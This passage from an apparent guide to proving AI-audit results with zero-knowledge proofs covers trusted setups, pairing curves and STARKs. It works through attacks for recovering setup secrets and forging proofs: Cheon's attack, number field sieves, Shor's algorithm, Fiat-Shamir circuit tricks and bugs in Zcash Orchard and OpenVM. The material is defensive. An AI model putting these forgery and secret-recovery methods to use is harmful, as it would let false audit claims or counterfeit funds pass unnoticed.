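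In the group of 101 elements, suppose an attacker wants the number behind [7]. They list [10], [20], [30] and so on up to [100]. They then add [1] to [7] repeatedly and get [8], [9] and [10]. The third result is on the list, so the number is 10 − 3 = 7. This method takes at most about 20 additions, compared with up to 100 for trying every number. BN254's group has about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so the same method takes about 2¹²⁷ steps.

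### Cheon's attack on long strings

The plain search uses only [1] and [τ], but a powers of tau string also contains [τ²], [τ³] and so on. In 2006 Jung Hee Cheon showed in *Security Analysis of the Strong Diffie-Hellman Problem* that one of these extra points, [τᵈ], makes τ easier to find if d divides r − 1, where r is the number of elements in the group.

The KZG string from the earlier example was [1], [7], [49], [40], [78]. Its last point is [τ⁴], and 4 divides 101 − 1 = 100. Every number from 1 to 100 is a power of 2 modulo 101, so τ = 2ᵏ for some k. The attacker finds k in two stages:

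- Since τ⁴ = 16ᵏ and 16²⁵ = 1, the powers of 16 repeat after 25 values. The attacker lists 16⁵, 16¹⁰, 16¹⁵, 16²⁰ and 16²⁵ in hidden form, which gives [95], [36], [87], [84] and [1]. They then multiply [78] by 16 and get [36], because 78 × 16 = 1,248 = 36. So 16ᵏ⁺¹ = 16¹⁰, and k is 9, 34, 59 or 84.
- These four values of k give 7, 70, 94 and 31 as candidates for τ. The attacker multiplies [1] by each candidate and compares the result with the published [τ]. The first one, 7, matches.

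The first stage searches 25 values, taking about √25 steps for each of its two lists, and the second searches four. In general, the first stage takes about √(r/d) steps and the second about √d. The saving is small in the toy group but large for a long string. With 2²⁸ powers on BN254, r/d is 2²²⁶, so the first stage takes about 2¹¹³ steps and the second 2¹⁴. Security drops from 127 bits to about 113. In practice the attack takes a little more work, because each step multiplies a point by a large number instead of doing a single addition.

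Cheon's condition on d would rarely help an attacker on a randomly chosen curve. SNARK designers, however, choose curves where a large power of 2 divides r − 1, because this speeds up the prover's work with polynomials. For BN254 the largest such power is 2²⁸, and Perpetual Powers of Tau is long enough to include the point for d = 2²⁸.

Each fourfold increase in the string's length removes only one more bit of security. Zcash's Powers of Tau string, with 4.2 million powers on BLS12-381, leaves about 117 bits of security against Cheon's attack, and Ethereum's longest string leaves about 120. Groth16 keys publish no higher powers of δ, so the attack does not apply to δ. No one could carry out 2¹¹³ steps, so the length of the string would be a minor concern if the curves had no other weakness.

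### Why pairing curves are weaker than their size suggests

The pairing that lets an auditor check proofs also gives an attacker another way to look for τ. Anyone can compute e([τ]₁, [1]₂), which encodes the same τ in the third group. The elements of that group are numbers in a large finite field, and unlike points on a curve, they can split into small factors.

Ordinary numbers modulo 101 illustrate how this helps. Here the hidden form of x is 2ˣ, and the exponents wrap around at 100. The attacker tries exponents until the results have only small factors:

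- 2⁷ = 128 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. Three times the exponent for 3 must therefore be 7, which makes that exponent 69, because 3 × 69 = 207 = 7.
- 2²⁵ = 10 = 2 × 5, so the exponent for 5 is 24.

The attacker factors the hidden value 45 as 3 × 3 × 5 and adds the table's exponents for those factors. The sum is 69 + 69 + 24 = 162, which is 62 modulo 100, so the secret is 62. The same table works for the next target, 75. Since 75 = 3 × 5 × 5, its exponent is 69 + 24 + 24 = 117, which is 17 modulo 100.

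The number field sieve applies this idea to very large fields, using mathematical structure to keep the numbers that have to factor as small as possible. In the fields behind BN254 and BLS12-381, each element consists of 12 numbers modulo the curve's prime. *Finesse* (2025), a framework for designing pairing hardware, gives the total size as 3,039 bits for BN254 and 4,569 bits for BLS12-381. *High-Order Galois Automorphisms for TNFS Linear Algebra* (Al Aswad, Pierrot and Thomé, 2026) describes the tower number field sieve, a variant that builds the field in layers, as the most efficient when the count of numbers per element is not prime, as is the case here. The primes of these curves also come from short formulas, which make pairings fast but also help the sieve.

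According to Al Aswad and colleagues, the two steps that take the most computation are collecting relations like the two above and then solving them together as a system of equations. Both steps depend only on the field, so an attacker who completed them once for BN254 could find further secrets on that curve with little extra computation. These include τ from Ignition, τ from Perpetual Powers of Tau and δ from one Groth16 key after another. Neither a new ceremony on the same curve nor further contributions to an old string would prevent this.

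### How the estimates fell

Many software libraries adopted BN254 as a curve with 128-bit security. In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu presented an improved tower sieve. Kanno and Wahby (2026), in the draft internet standard *Pairing-Friendly Curves*, conclude that this sieve reduces BN254's security to no more than 100 bits. NCC Group's *Estimating the bit security of pairing friendly curves* introduces this line of work, which has lowered security estimates for several curves still in use.

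Later estimates for BN254 stayed close to that figure. *Finesse* lists 100 bits for BN254 and 123 for BLS12-381. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of a security audit, gives about 102 bits and says that Zcash moved to BLS12-381 for this reason. All these figures are extrapolations, since nobody has publicly run the sieve on a field this large.

Designers continued to rely on the 100-bit figure until recently. In *Praxis* (November 2026), Tse, Vanjani and Vesely described an encryption scheme that aims for 100-bit security and uses a valid Groth16 proof on BN254 as the decryption key. They note that whoever kept the setup's secret could decrypt every message made for that key, so recovering the secret would expose data as well as allow forgeries.

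### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and two other US government cybersecurity agencies announced that American AI companies had reported findings that affect some cryptography already in use. The agencies urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) quotes their assessment that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the affected algorithms.

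Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers using unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some internet security systems. According to Halvorsen's (2026) InsideBitcoins article *Buterin*, the two companies withheld the methods and restricted access to the details. They said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

On 6 December, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation advised people to treat BN254 as insecure. The Foundation advised Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports the Foundation's view that today's computers could attack the curve, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets are safe. Ordinary wallets use secp256k1, a curve without an efficient pairing, so an attacker cannot move the problem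 into a field where the sieve works.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, estimated that BN254 has about 78 bits of security, or perhaps 60 if rumoured advances are real. He said the 78-bit figure was not based on a new attack. He wrote that BLS12-381, which Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks, was "maybe within nation-state reach" and no longer comfortably safe. Halvorsen notes that this remark relied on unverified "whisper networks".

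| Method of finding τ | BN254 | BLS12-381 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 127 bits | 127 bits |
| Cheon's attack on the longest string mentioned above | 113 bits | 117 bits |
| Tower sieve, estimates before December 2026 | 100–102 bits | 123 bits |
| Buterin, December 2026 | About 78 bits, perhaps 60 | No longer comfortably safe |

A 100-bit attack takes about four million times as much work as a 78-bit one. A popular Bitcoin-mining machine computes about 110 trillion hashes a second, according to Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. A thousand such machines would need about 365,000 years to compute 2¹⁰⁰ hashes, 32 days for 2⁷⁸ and ten seconds for 2⁶⁰. An attack would take longer, because the steps of a sieve take more computation than hashes and the system of equations is difficult to spread over many machines.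 Even so, a government or a large company could carry out a 78-bit attack, though not a 100-bit one.

Charles Guillemet of the hardware-wallet company Ledger and Ariel Gabizon, who found the Zcash flaw, objected to the warning. There are reasons to doubt the 78-bit figure. Cheon's attack cannot explain it, since even the longest string leaves BN254 with 113 bits of security, and the earlier sieve estimates are all about 22 bits above the 78-bit figure. Nine Bitcoin developers had said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack. However, they had no access to non-public information and were mainly concerned with a different curve.

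On the other hand, the Foundation had little to gain from a false alarm about a curve that so many applications on Ethereum use. Its public statements do not establish whether the restricted findings concern pairing curves. An auditor who abandons BN254 needlessly ends up with longer proofs or a new setup. That is a much less serious mistake than continuing to use the curve if it is broken, which could lead the auditor to accept forged proofs without ever finding out.

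### Recovering τ with a quantum computer

BLS12-381 has a wider margin against the sieve, but a large quantum computer could attack both curves. Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, finds discrete logarithms by looking for a pattern in the sums a × [1] + b × [τ]. If τ is 7, the pairs a = 7, b = 0 and a = 0, b = 1 both give [7], and the sum stays the same whenever a falls by 7 and b rises by 1. An ordinary computer has to search for two pairs that give the same point. A quantum computer can prepare a state that combines all the pairs, compute the sums in that state, and use a final measurement to reveal the pattern, from which the attacker calculates τ.

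Babbush and colleagues call this an "on-setup" attack when the target is a system's fixed public parameters. Their example is recovering the toxic waste from a powers of tau ceremony. The attacker needs the quantum computer only once and can make every later forgery on an ordinary computer. They list Tornado Cash and the system that uses Ethereum's KZG string among the exposed targets. In Tornado Cash, an attacker could withdraw other people's deposits unnoticed until the pool was empty.

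Their resource figures are for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. They give two versions of the computation:

- At most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates.
- At most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made from many physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that either version would fit on a superconducting machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, compared with about nine million for an earlier design. They allow 15 microseconds for each Toffoli gate, a basic operation on three logical qubits, so 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes.

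Speed matters much less for recovering τ than for stealing a Bitcoin payment, because the string is permanent, while a thief has to intercept a payment within about ten minutes. Machines built from neutral atoms or trapped ions are 100 to 1,000 times slower. If the whole computation slowed in proportion, it would take between 30 hours and 12 days. The attacker could also split the work. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) describes a variant of Shor's algorithm that needs up to half as many group operations per run but more runs.

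#### How reliable the figures are

Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits for attacking elliptic curves to avoid helping attackers, and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. They committed to the secret circuit with a hash, derived nine thousand random test inputs from the circuit, and proved that it added points correctly on those inputs. The last step of the proof used Groth16, so their evidence for the attack relied on a proof system that the attack would break.

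The security firm Trail of Bits exploited a fault in the first version of the proof software to forge a proof for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Babbush and colleagues corrected the software in a second version. The estimates held up. Two months after the paper appeared, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published open circuits with a similar number of qubits and about 10% fewer gates. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* was citing an estimate of 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates.

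#### From secp256k1 to the curves of SNARKs

No SNARK with a KZG string runs on secp256k1, since the curve lacks an efficient pairing. Babbush and colleagues did not make rigorous estimates for other curves, but they expect breaking BN254 to take only moderately more resources. BLS12-381 has longer coordinates, 381 bits instead of 256, so some parts of the computer's memory would have to be 50% larger. They still expect the first machines that can break secp256k1 to be able to break BLS12-381 too.

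Schrottenloher's results suggest the same for BN254. The special form of secp256k1's prime allows arithmetic shortcuts. His version for any prime of that length doesn't use them, and it needs about 2.8 million Toffoli gates for each point addition, compared with 1.9 million for secp256k1, with almost the same number of qubits.

Quantum computers are still far from able to run this attack. In the mailing-list thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked how much time lay between the attack and 2029, the date in Google's plan for changing its cryptography. Ivezic replied in April 2026 that the longest error-corrected computations so far had about 10,000 operations. The attack on secp256k1 needs 7,000 times as many Toffoli gates. He also pointed to a new claim, with many caveats, that as few as 10,000 neutral-atom qubits could run Shor's algorithm. The algorithms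 have improved faster than most people expected, so an auditor should not treat today's hardware gap as a fixed number of years.

### Old proofs and audits that must last

Suppose a developer proved in 2024 that its model passed 990 of 1,000 tests, using a string on BN254, and an attacker recovers τ in 2029. The recovery does not make the developer's claim false, and an auditor who checked the proof in 2024 can still rely on it, provided nobody had τ then. But a customer who first sees the proof in 2030 cannot tell whether the developer made it in 2024 or forged it in 2029 and backdated it.

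A reliable timestamp would solve this if it were earlier than the first recovery of τ. The developer could, for example, publish a hash of the proof on a blockchain in 2024, which would show that the proof existed then. But nobody can know when τ was first recovered, because an attacker has every reason to keep quiet. If known methods can reduce BN254 to Buterin's estimate of 78 bits, a well-funded attacker may have been able to break the curve before the warning, so a timestamp from early 2026 is not a complete defence.

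A timestamp also doesn't protect a KZG commitment to the weights, because anyone with τ can make a different model match even an old commitment. To guard against this, the developer can publish a hash of the weights with the KZG commitment and prove at that time that both cover the same weights. An attacker with τ still cannot find a second model with the same hash.

The hash also makes it possible to replace the proof later. If the developer keeps the weights and test cases, it can rerun the computation and prove the result in another proof system, with the old hash in the public inputs to show that the model is the same. An auditor who wants a result to stand for ten years could require the developer to keep both for that time, with an encrypted copy of the weights in safe storage. Without a copy, nobody can renew the proof if the developer deletes the weights or goes out of business.

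A larger curve gives some protection against the sieve. *Finesse* lists BLS24-509 at 192 bits of security, though further advances in the sieve would lower this estimate too. The developer would need a new ceremony to switch curves, because a string cannot be moved between them. Larger curves offer little protection against quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues calculate that breaking a curve with a 1,024-bit prime would need almost 5,000 logical qubits and take about 64 times as long as breaking a 256-bit curve, and they warn that little time may pass between the two breaks.

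Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. An audit certificate issued in December 2026 that regulators may consult until 2036 would outlast that change by nine years. If the certificate has to rest on a single proof until then, the developer should use a hash-based proof system rather than one built on BN254 or BLS12-381. If a short Groth16 proof is necessary, for example because a blockchain has to check it, the auditor can also keep the longer hash-based proof that it wraps and rely on that one once the curve is broken.

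## Proof systems without a secret setup and what they assume instead

A transparent proof system has no trapdoor, because its public parameters are only a choice of hash function or points made by hashing a phrase. Transparent systems still depend on assumptions. Some of the best known assume that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so a large enough quantum computer would break them, as it would KZG.

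### How a STARK works

A STARK ("scalable transparent argument of knowledge") needs only a hash function. The example below shows a proof of the score in an audit of four test cases, using the 17-element field from earlier.

The developer first writes down the execution trace, a table with one row for each step of the computation. Here it has a single column, the number of passes so far. If the model fails only the third case, the trace is 1, 2, 2, 3. Each row must equal the previous one or be greater by 1.

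The developer next computes the low-degree extension of the trace. The first step is to find the polynomial that takes the four trace values at X = 1, 4, 16 and 13. These points are successive powers of 4, so the row after the one at X is at 4X. The polynomial is f(X) = 3X³ + 8X² + 5X + 2, and the developer evaluates it at eight other points. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so changing a single row of the trace changes at least five of the eight values. Spot checks can therefore catch a change to just one row.

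The rule becomes a statement about division, as in PLONK. Let d(X) = f(4X) − f(X). Then d × (d − 1) must be zero at X = 1, 4 and 16, so (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16) must divide it. The quotient is q(X) = 4X³ + 3X² + 9X. If the developer's total had jumped from 2 passes to 4, the division would leave a remainder. Similar rules, omitted here, fix the first row and the final total.

| Point x | 3 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
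|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| q(x) | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| f(x) + 3q(x) | 10 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 5 |

The developer commits to the f and q rows with separate Merkle trees and publishes the two roots. The auditor can now ask for any value, but also needs to know that both rows come from polynomials of degree 3 or less. The auditor picks a random number, say 3, and the developer combines the rows into g = f + 3q, which is 15X³ + 15X + 2.

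FRI, the folding test used in most STARKs, then shrinks g. The points come in pairs x and −x, such as 3 and 14. The developer separates the even and odd powers, g(X) = 2 + X × (15 + 15X²), and the auditor sends a random number, say 2. The folded polynomial is 2 + 2 × (15 + 15Y) = 13Y + 15, where Y stands for X². Its values at the points 9, 2, 8 and 15 are 13, 7, 0 and 6, and the developer commits to them with another Merkle tree. After a second fold with the random number 5, only the constant 12 remains, and the developer sends it openly.

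The auditor now queries a random point, say 3:

- f is 0 at 3 and 6 at 12, so d = 6 and d × (d − 1) = 30 = 13. The quotient gives 9 × (3 − 1)(3 − 4)(3 − 16) = 81 = 13, which matches.
- The combined values are 0 + 3 × 9 = 10 at 3, and 12 + 3 × 11 = 11 at 14.
- The even part is (10 + 11)/2 = 2 and the odd part is (10 − 11)/(2 × 3) = 14. The fold is 2 + 2 × 14 = 13, the committed value at 9.
- The values 13 at 9 and 0 at 8 fold to 15 + 5 × 13 = 80 = 12, the constant.

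Each query reveals a few values of f, and four values are enough to reconstruct this f. STARKs that must keep weights secret therefore mix random values into the trace.

### Challenges from a hash function

The auditor in this example sent random numbers at several points. To turn the exchange into a file that anyone can check later, the developer uses the Fiat-Shamir method. It computes each random number as a hash of everything committed so far, so changing a commitment changes every random number after it.

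A false claim with a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success would almost certainly fail in a live exchange. With Fiat-Shamir, however, a developer can alter a masking value, hash again and repeat in private until the challenges are favourable, which takes about 2⁴⁰ attempts. Designers therefore aim to make cheating take about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ attempts. A quantum computer could in principle succeed in about the square root of that many, but each attempt would be a long quantum computation and the search is hard to split among machines.

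Security proofs usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function, which Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) call an idealised model in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. But a real hash function is a short program that a circuit can also run. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used that fact to forge proofs in a system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a circuit layer by layer. Their circuit itself computes the hash that will choose the verifier's test point, then produces a wrong output whose error is zero at that point. In the earlier example, x² + 1 and 5x − 5 agree at 2 and 3, so a circuit that could work out that the test point would be 2 could pass one off as the other.

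The attack works whichever hash function the designers choose. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also showed how to rewrite any circuit, without changing what it computes, so that a prover can produce an accepted proof of a false output. An auditor who accepts a circuit from the developer should therefore read its gates as well as test its behaviour. Banning circuits that contain the hash function would rule out recursion, where one proof confirms that another passes its check, because the recursive circuit needs the hash function to recompute the inner proof's challenges.

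### How many queries a proof needs

The eight values of g form a Reed-Solomon codeword, which is a list of a low-degree polynomial's values at many points. The code's rate ρ is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points, here 4/8. A cheating prover commits to a list that is not a codeword but agrees with one at as many points as possible. Each query fails to detect the cheating with probability equal to the fraction of points where the two lists agree.

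A cheating prover can always reach agreement ρ, because some cubic passes through any four of the eight values. The threshold that matters is the agreement above which the folding test is sure to treat a list as a codeword. An older, simpler argument covers thresholds down to (1 + ρ)/2, and later proofs cover them down to √ρ, the Johnson bound. Many designers assumed that the threshold could go down to ρ, the code's capacity.

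At the Johnson bound with ρ = 1/4, a query misses with probability 1/2, so 128 queries give a failure chance of 2⁻¹²⁸. At capacity, a query misses with probability 1/4, so 64 queries would give the same failure chance.

| Rate | Queries with threshold (1 + ρ)/2 | Queries at the Johnson bound | Queries at capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 309 | 256 | 128 |
| 1/4 | 189 | 128 | 64 |
| 1/16 | 141 | 64 | 32 |

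A lower rate requires the prover to compute and hash a longer list. Queries determine most of the proof's length. Suppose the developer commits to 2¹⁸ numbers, about the number of weights in the small language model that South and colleagues tested. At rate 1/4 the list has 2²⁰ values, and each query needs a Merkle path in each of 18 rounds, for a total of 189 hashes of 32 bytes. Each query therefore takes about 6 kilobytes, so 64 queries take about 390 kilobytes and 128 take about 770. Real systems shorten the proof by folding several steps at once and sharing parts of the paths.

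### The proximity-gap conjectures

FRI tests f + 3q, where 3 is a random multiplier, instead of testing f and q separately. Suppose the developer changes f at point 3 from 0 to 1 and q from 9 to 3. The combination is still 10 modulo 17, so it hides both changes. Any other multiplier would expose them. A proximity gap guarantees that multipliers that hide changes are rare. If f + zq is close to a codeword for more than a certain threshold of values z, then f and q must both be close to codewords at the same points. The chance of drawing a z that hides changes is therefore at most that threshold divided by the size of the field. Each fold relies on the same guarantee, since it combines an even and an odd part.

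*On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) strengthened the guarantee above the Johnson bound by reducing the limit on lucky numbers from a multiple of n² to a multiple of n, where n is the length of the list. For n = 2²⁰, ignoring constant factors, a field of 2¹⁴⁸ elements now gives 128-bit security, where the old result required 2¹⁶⁸.

The same paper refuted the central conjecture about the region beyond, that the count of lucky numbers stays below a fixed power of n all the way to capacity. For any such power, some codes exceed it. In the same month, Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved the up-to-capacity conjectures behind several hash-based systems and proposed weaker replacements. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, then gave a simple counterexample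 for prime fields, which Kambiré (2026) worked out in detail in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*.

That last counterexample lies within a distance of about 1/log n of capacity. For a list of 2²⁰ values, taking the distance as 1/20 for illustration, a designer at rate 1/4 would plan for agreement 0.30 instead of 0.25 and need 74 queries instead of 64. A designer who relies only on proven results would need 128. The refutations therefore add few queries if the rest of the conjecture holds, but they showed that the conjecture was a poor basis for a security level. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation's cryptographers warned that an advertised 100 bits of security might really be 80, in a post that ETHPanda translated in *zkEVM 竞速结束*.

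*Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out these questions, and the Foundation offered a million-dollar award, the Proximity Prize, for settling them. Much of the answer came in September. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding every codeword close to a given list, at any fixed distance from capacity. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extends it to proximity gaps over prime fields. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) give a simplified account that also covers larger fields built on a big enough prime, and they credit AI tools with much of the work in both advances.

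These theorems do not yet justify using 64 queries. For a list of n values, Jeronimo bounds the number of lucky numbers by n^C, where the constant C depends on the distance from capacity and can be very large. If C were only 10, the bound would allow 2²⁰⁰ lucky numbers for a list of 2²⁰ values, and 128-bit security would need a field of 2³²⁸ elements. Deployed systems commonly draw their challenges from fields of fewer than 2²⁰⁰ elements. Jeronimo acknowledges that the constants are impractical and that the largest safe distance is still unknown.

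The choice of field matters too. Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026), in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes*, proved that some codes stop being list-decodable almost immediately past the Johnson bound. For example, a code of rate 1/4 that uses every element of a field of size n = 16ᵗ reaches this bound at agreement 1/2. Just below that agreement, the number of codewords near a single list of values can grow faster than any power of n.

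According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), deployed systems target 128 bits of security, but that level is guaranteed only if the conjectures are true. An auditor can avoid relying on the conjectures by asking for a security level that the developer has calculated from proven bounds, and accepting a longer proof. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) also set targets for provable security in the systems that prove its blocks, calling for 100 provable bits with proofs of at most 600 kibibytes by May 2026, and 128 provable bits with proofs of at most 300 kibibytes by the end of 2026.

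### Transparent systems that rest on discrete logarithms

Most modern proof systems have two layers. eth-act, a documentation site about Ethereum's provers, describes them as an interactive proof at the foundation and a polynomial commitment that turns it into a usable argument. FRI is one way to build the commitment. Using a different commitment changes the assumptions and the size of the proof, often without changing the interactive proof.

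Bulletproofs, from 2017, builds its commitments from an inner-product argument. The parameters are one curve point for each committed number, all made by hashing. Take two weights, 5 and 8, in the group of 101 elements, and let the public points be [3] and [10]. The commitment is 5 × [3] + 8 × [10] = [95]. Instead of sending both weights, the developer proceeds as follows:

- It sends the two cross terms, 5 × [10] = [50] and 8 × [3] = [24].
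- The hash gives a challenge, say 2, whose inverse is 51.
- The developer merges the weights into 5 + 2 × 8 = 21 and sends that.
- The auditor merges the points into [3] + 51 × [10] = [8], and the commitment into [95] + 51 × [50] + 2 × [24] = [67].
- The check succeeds because 21 × 8 = 168 = 67.

Each round halves the list and adds two points to the proof, so 2¹⁸ weights need 18 rounds and 36 points, a little over a kilobyte. However, the auditor has to combine all 262,144 public points, one per weight, which is slow. Halo 2, which Zcash built for its Orchard pool, pairs this kind of commitment with PLONK-style circuits and lets a verifier spread most of that work across many proofs.

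Hyrax, from 2018, arranges the weights in a square, and the developer commits to each row with one elliptic-curve point. For 512 rows of 512 weights, the commitment is 512 points. To open a value, the developer sends a linear combination of the rows, and the auditor checks it against the same combination of the points. The auditor's work falls to about a thousand point multiplications, but the commitment and the opening take about 16 kilobytes each.

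Neither system has a secret to leak, but like a Pedersen commitment, each is binding only while nobody can find the number that relates two of its public points. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could find it, and the public points are as permanent a target as a KZG string. These systems need no pairing, so they can use ordinary curves, which avoid the sieve attacks on pairing curves.

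Versions of the same proof system can differ in whether they have a trapdoor. Developers have also made a version of Halo 2 that uses KZG commitments, which require an SRS.

### Newer hash-based and lattice-based systems

FRI uses the same rate in every round, while WHIR, published in 2024, lowers the rate each round. If each round divides the number of coefficients by 16 but only halves the number of points, the rate falls from 1/4 to 1/32 and then 1/256, and the rounds need 128, 52 and 32 queries at the Johnson bound. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the Foundation points to WHIR as one way to reach its targets. BaseFold, from 2023, generalises folding to other codes, which lets a prover work in almost any large field. This avoids translating numbers between fields, but proofs with those codes can run to megabytes.

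Lattice-based systems commit to a list of small numbers by multiplying it by a public random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. Anyone who could open a commitment in two ways could subtract the openings and get a nonzero list of small numbers that the matrix sends to zero. Finding such a list is the short integer solution problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. LaBRADOR, from 2022, proves a circuit with about a million constraints in 58 kilobytes, and Greyhound, from 2024, opens a polynomial with about a billion coefficients in 53 kilobytes.

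The table compares commitments to 2¹⁸ numbers where the sizes follow from the calculations above, and gives typical published figures for the others.

| System | Main assumption | Opening proof | Verifier's work | Large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KZG, for comparison | Strong Diffie-Hellman and a deleted τ | 48 bytes | Two pairings | Breaks it |
| Bulletproofs, Halo 2 | Discrete logarithm | About 1.2 KB | 262,144 point multiplications, which Halo 2 can share among proofs | Breaks it |
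| Hyrax | Discrete logarithm | About 16 KB | About 1,000 point multiplications | Breaks it |
| FRI | Hash function | 390–770 KB before savings | Milliseconds | No practical attack known |
| WHIR | Hash function | Around 100 KB or more | Under a millisecond | No practical attack known |
| BaseFold | Hash function | Hundreds of KB to several MB | Milliseconds or more | No practical attack known |
| LaBRADOR, Greyhound | Short vectors in structured lattices | 50–60 KB | Slower than hash-based systems | No practical attack known |

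All these systems also rely on Fiat-Shamir when the proof has to be a standalone file. The smaller FRI and WHIR figures depend on properties of Reed-Solomon codes that no one has proved with practical constants.

The structured lattices in the last row repeat an algebraic pattern, which keeps the matrices small. In November 2026 Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial as each structured block gets larger. The attack is far less effective than older ones against the US government's lattice standards, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking them. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and advises using the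 highest available security levels and combining schemes based on different problems.

Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the case for them. Lattice proof systems use larger parameters and rely on a related but different problem, so the estimate for the standards does not directly apply to them. An auditor who needs a certificate to last ten years has better reason to trust a conservative hash function, which has no such structure to exploit.

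### Forgeries that need no trapdoor

Removing the trapdoor does not prevent mistakes in the circuit. Orchard uses Halo 2 without a ceremony, yet for four years anyone who knew that its circuit lacked one rule could have counterfeited Zcash in it. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* traces the flaw to an elliptic-curve multiplication in the circuit that accepted false inputs. The audit circuit would have a similar flaw if someone left out b × (b − 1) = 0, the rule that stops a developer from entering 990 as the result of one case.

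Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group, had hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for such flaws. Hornby found this one on 29 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before. On a private test network, his exploit created unlimited counterfeit coins. Developers deployed an emergency fix within days, but the flaw had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022.

Shielded Labs thinks earlier misuse was unlikely because expert reviewers had missed the flaw for years and Hornby had tools that few others had. This suggests that few people could have exploited the flaw, but because the payments are private, there is no cryptographic way to check whether anyone did. Schneier (2026) stresses the same uncertainty in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*. Shielded Labs has proposed moving all coins into a new pool and using the public count of coins, as in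 the older pool, to check for counterfeits. One forum user objected that a counterfeiter could move their coins before everyone else.

OpenVM is a zkVM, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs, and it uses FRI. The flaw was in a library that programs running inside OpenVM can call to check pairings, for instance to verify a Groth16 proof. The last step of a pairing raises a number to an enormous power, so the library let the prover supply two helper numbers that replace this step. One of them, a scaling factor, is harmless only if it belongs to a smaller field inside the one the pairing uses, because the enormous power turns every such number into 1. The library did not check this, so a prover could pass off any false pairing equation as true by choosing a scaling factor that made it balance.

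Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that zkSecurity's AI auditor found the flaw after more than nine hours of scanning. Simpler runs with general-purpose models had produced only unexploitable findings. The proof system itself was sound, and OpenVM fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

In October 2026 the makers of SP1, another zkVM, fixed a flaw in the program that checks proofs. According to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026), a malicious prover could misstate the dimensions of a block of data in the proof, and the verifier might then accept an invalid computation. An auditor should therefore record which versions of the circuit, libraries and verifier were used for each certificate, in order to know which certificates to recheck if a flaw is found later.

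### Wrapping a STARK in Groth16

A STARK proof of several hundred kilobytes costs too much to check on a blockchain, so developers often wrap it in a Groth16 proof. The Groth16 circuit recomputes the hashes, Merkle paths and folds of every query, and the blockchain receives 128 bytes instead of, say, 300 kibibytes.

The blockchain now checks only the Groth16 equation, so anyone with the wrapper's trapdoor can forge a proof without making a STARK. The wrapper brings back both phases of the trusted setup that the STARK avoided, along with the weakness of the pairing curve. If Buterin's estimate for BN254 is right, a 128-bit STARK wrapped on that curve gives the blockchain about 78 bits of security. A PLONK wrapper with KZG would need no phase 2 but would still depend on τ.

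In its July 2025 requirements for proving Ethereum blocks in real time, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out recursive wrappers that use trusted setups. An auditor who checks certificates on an ordinary computer can easily follow the same rule, since a 300-kibibyte file is smaller than most photographs.

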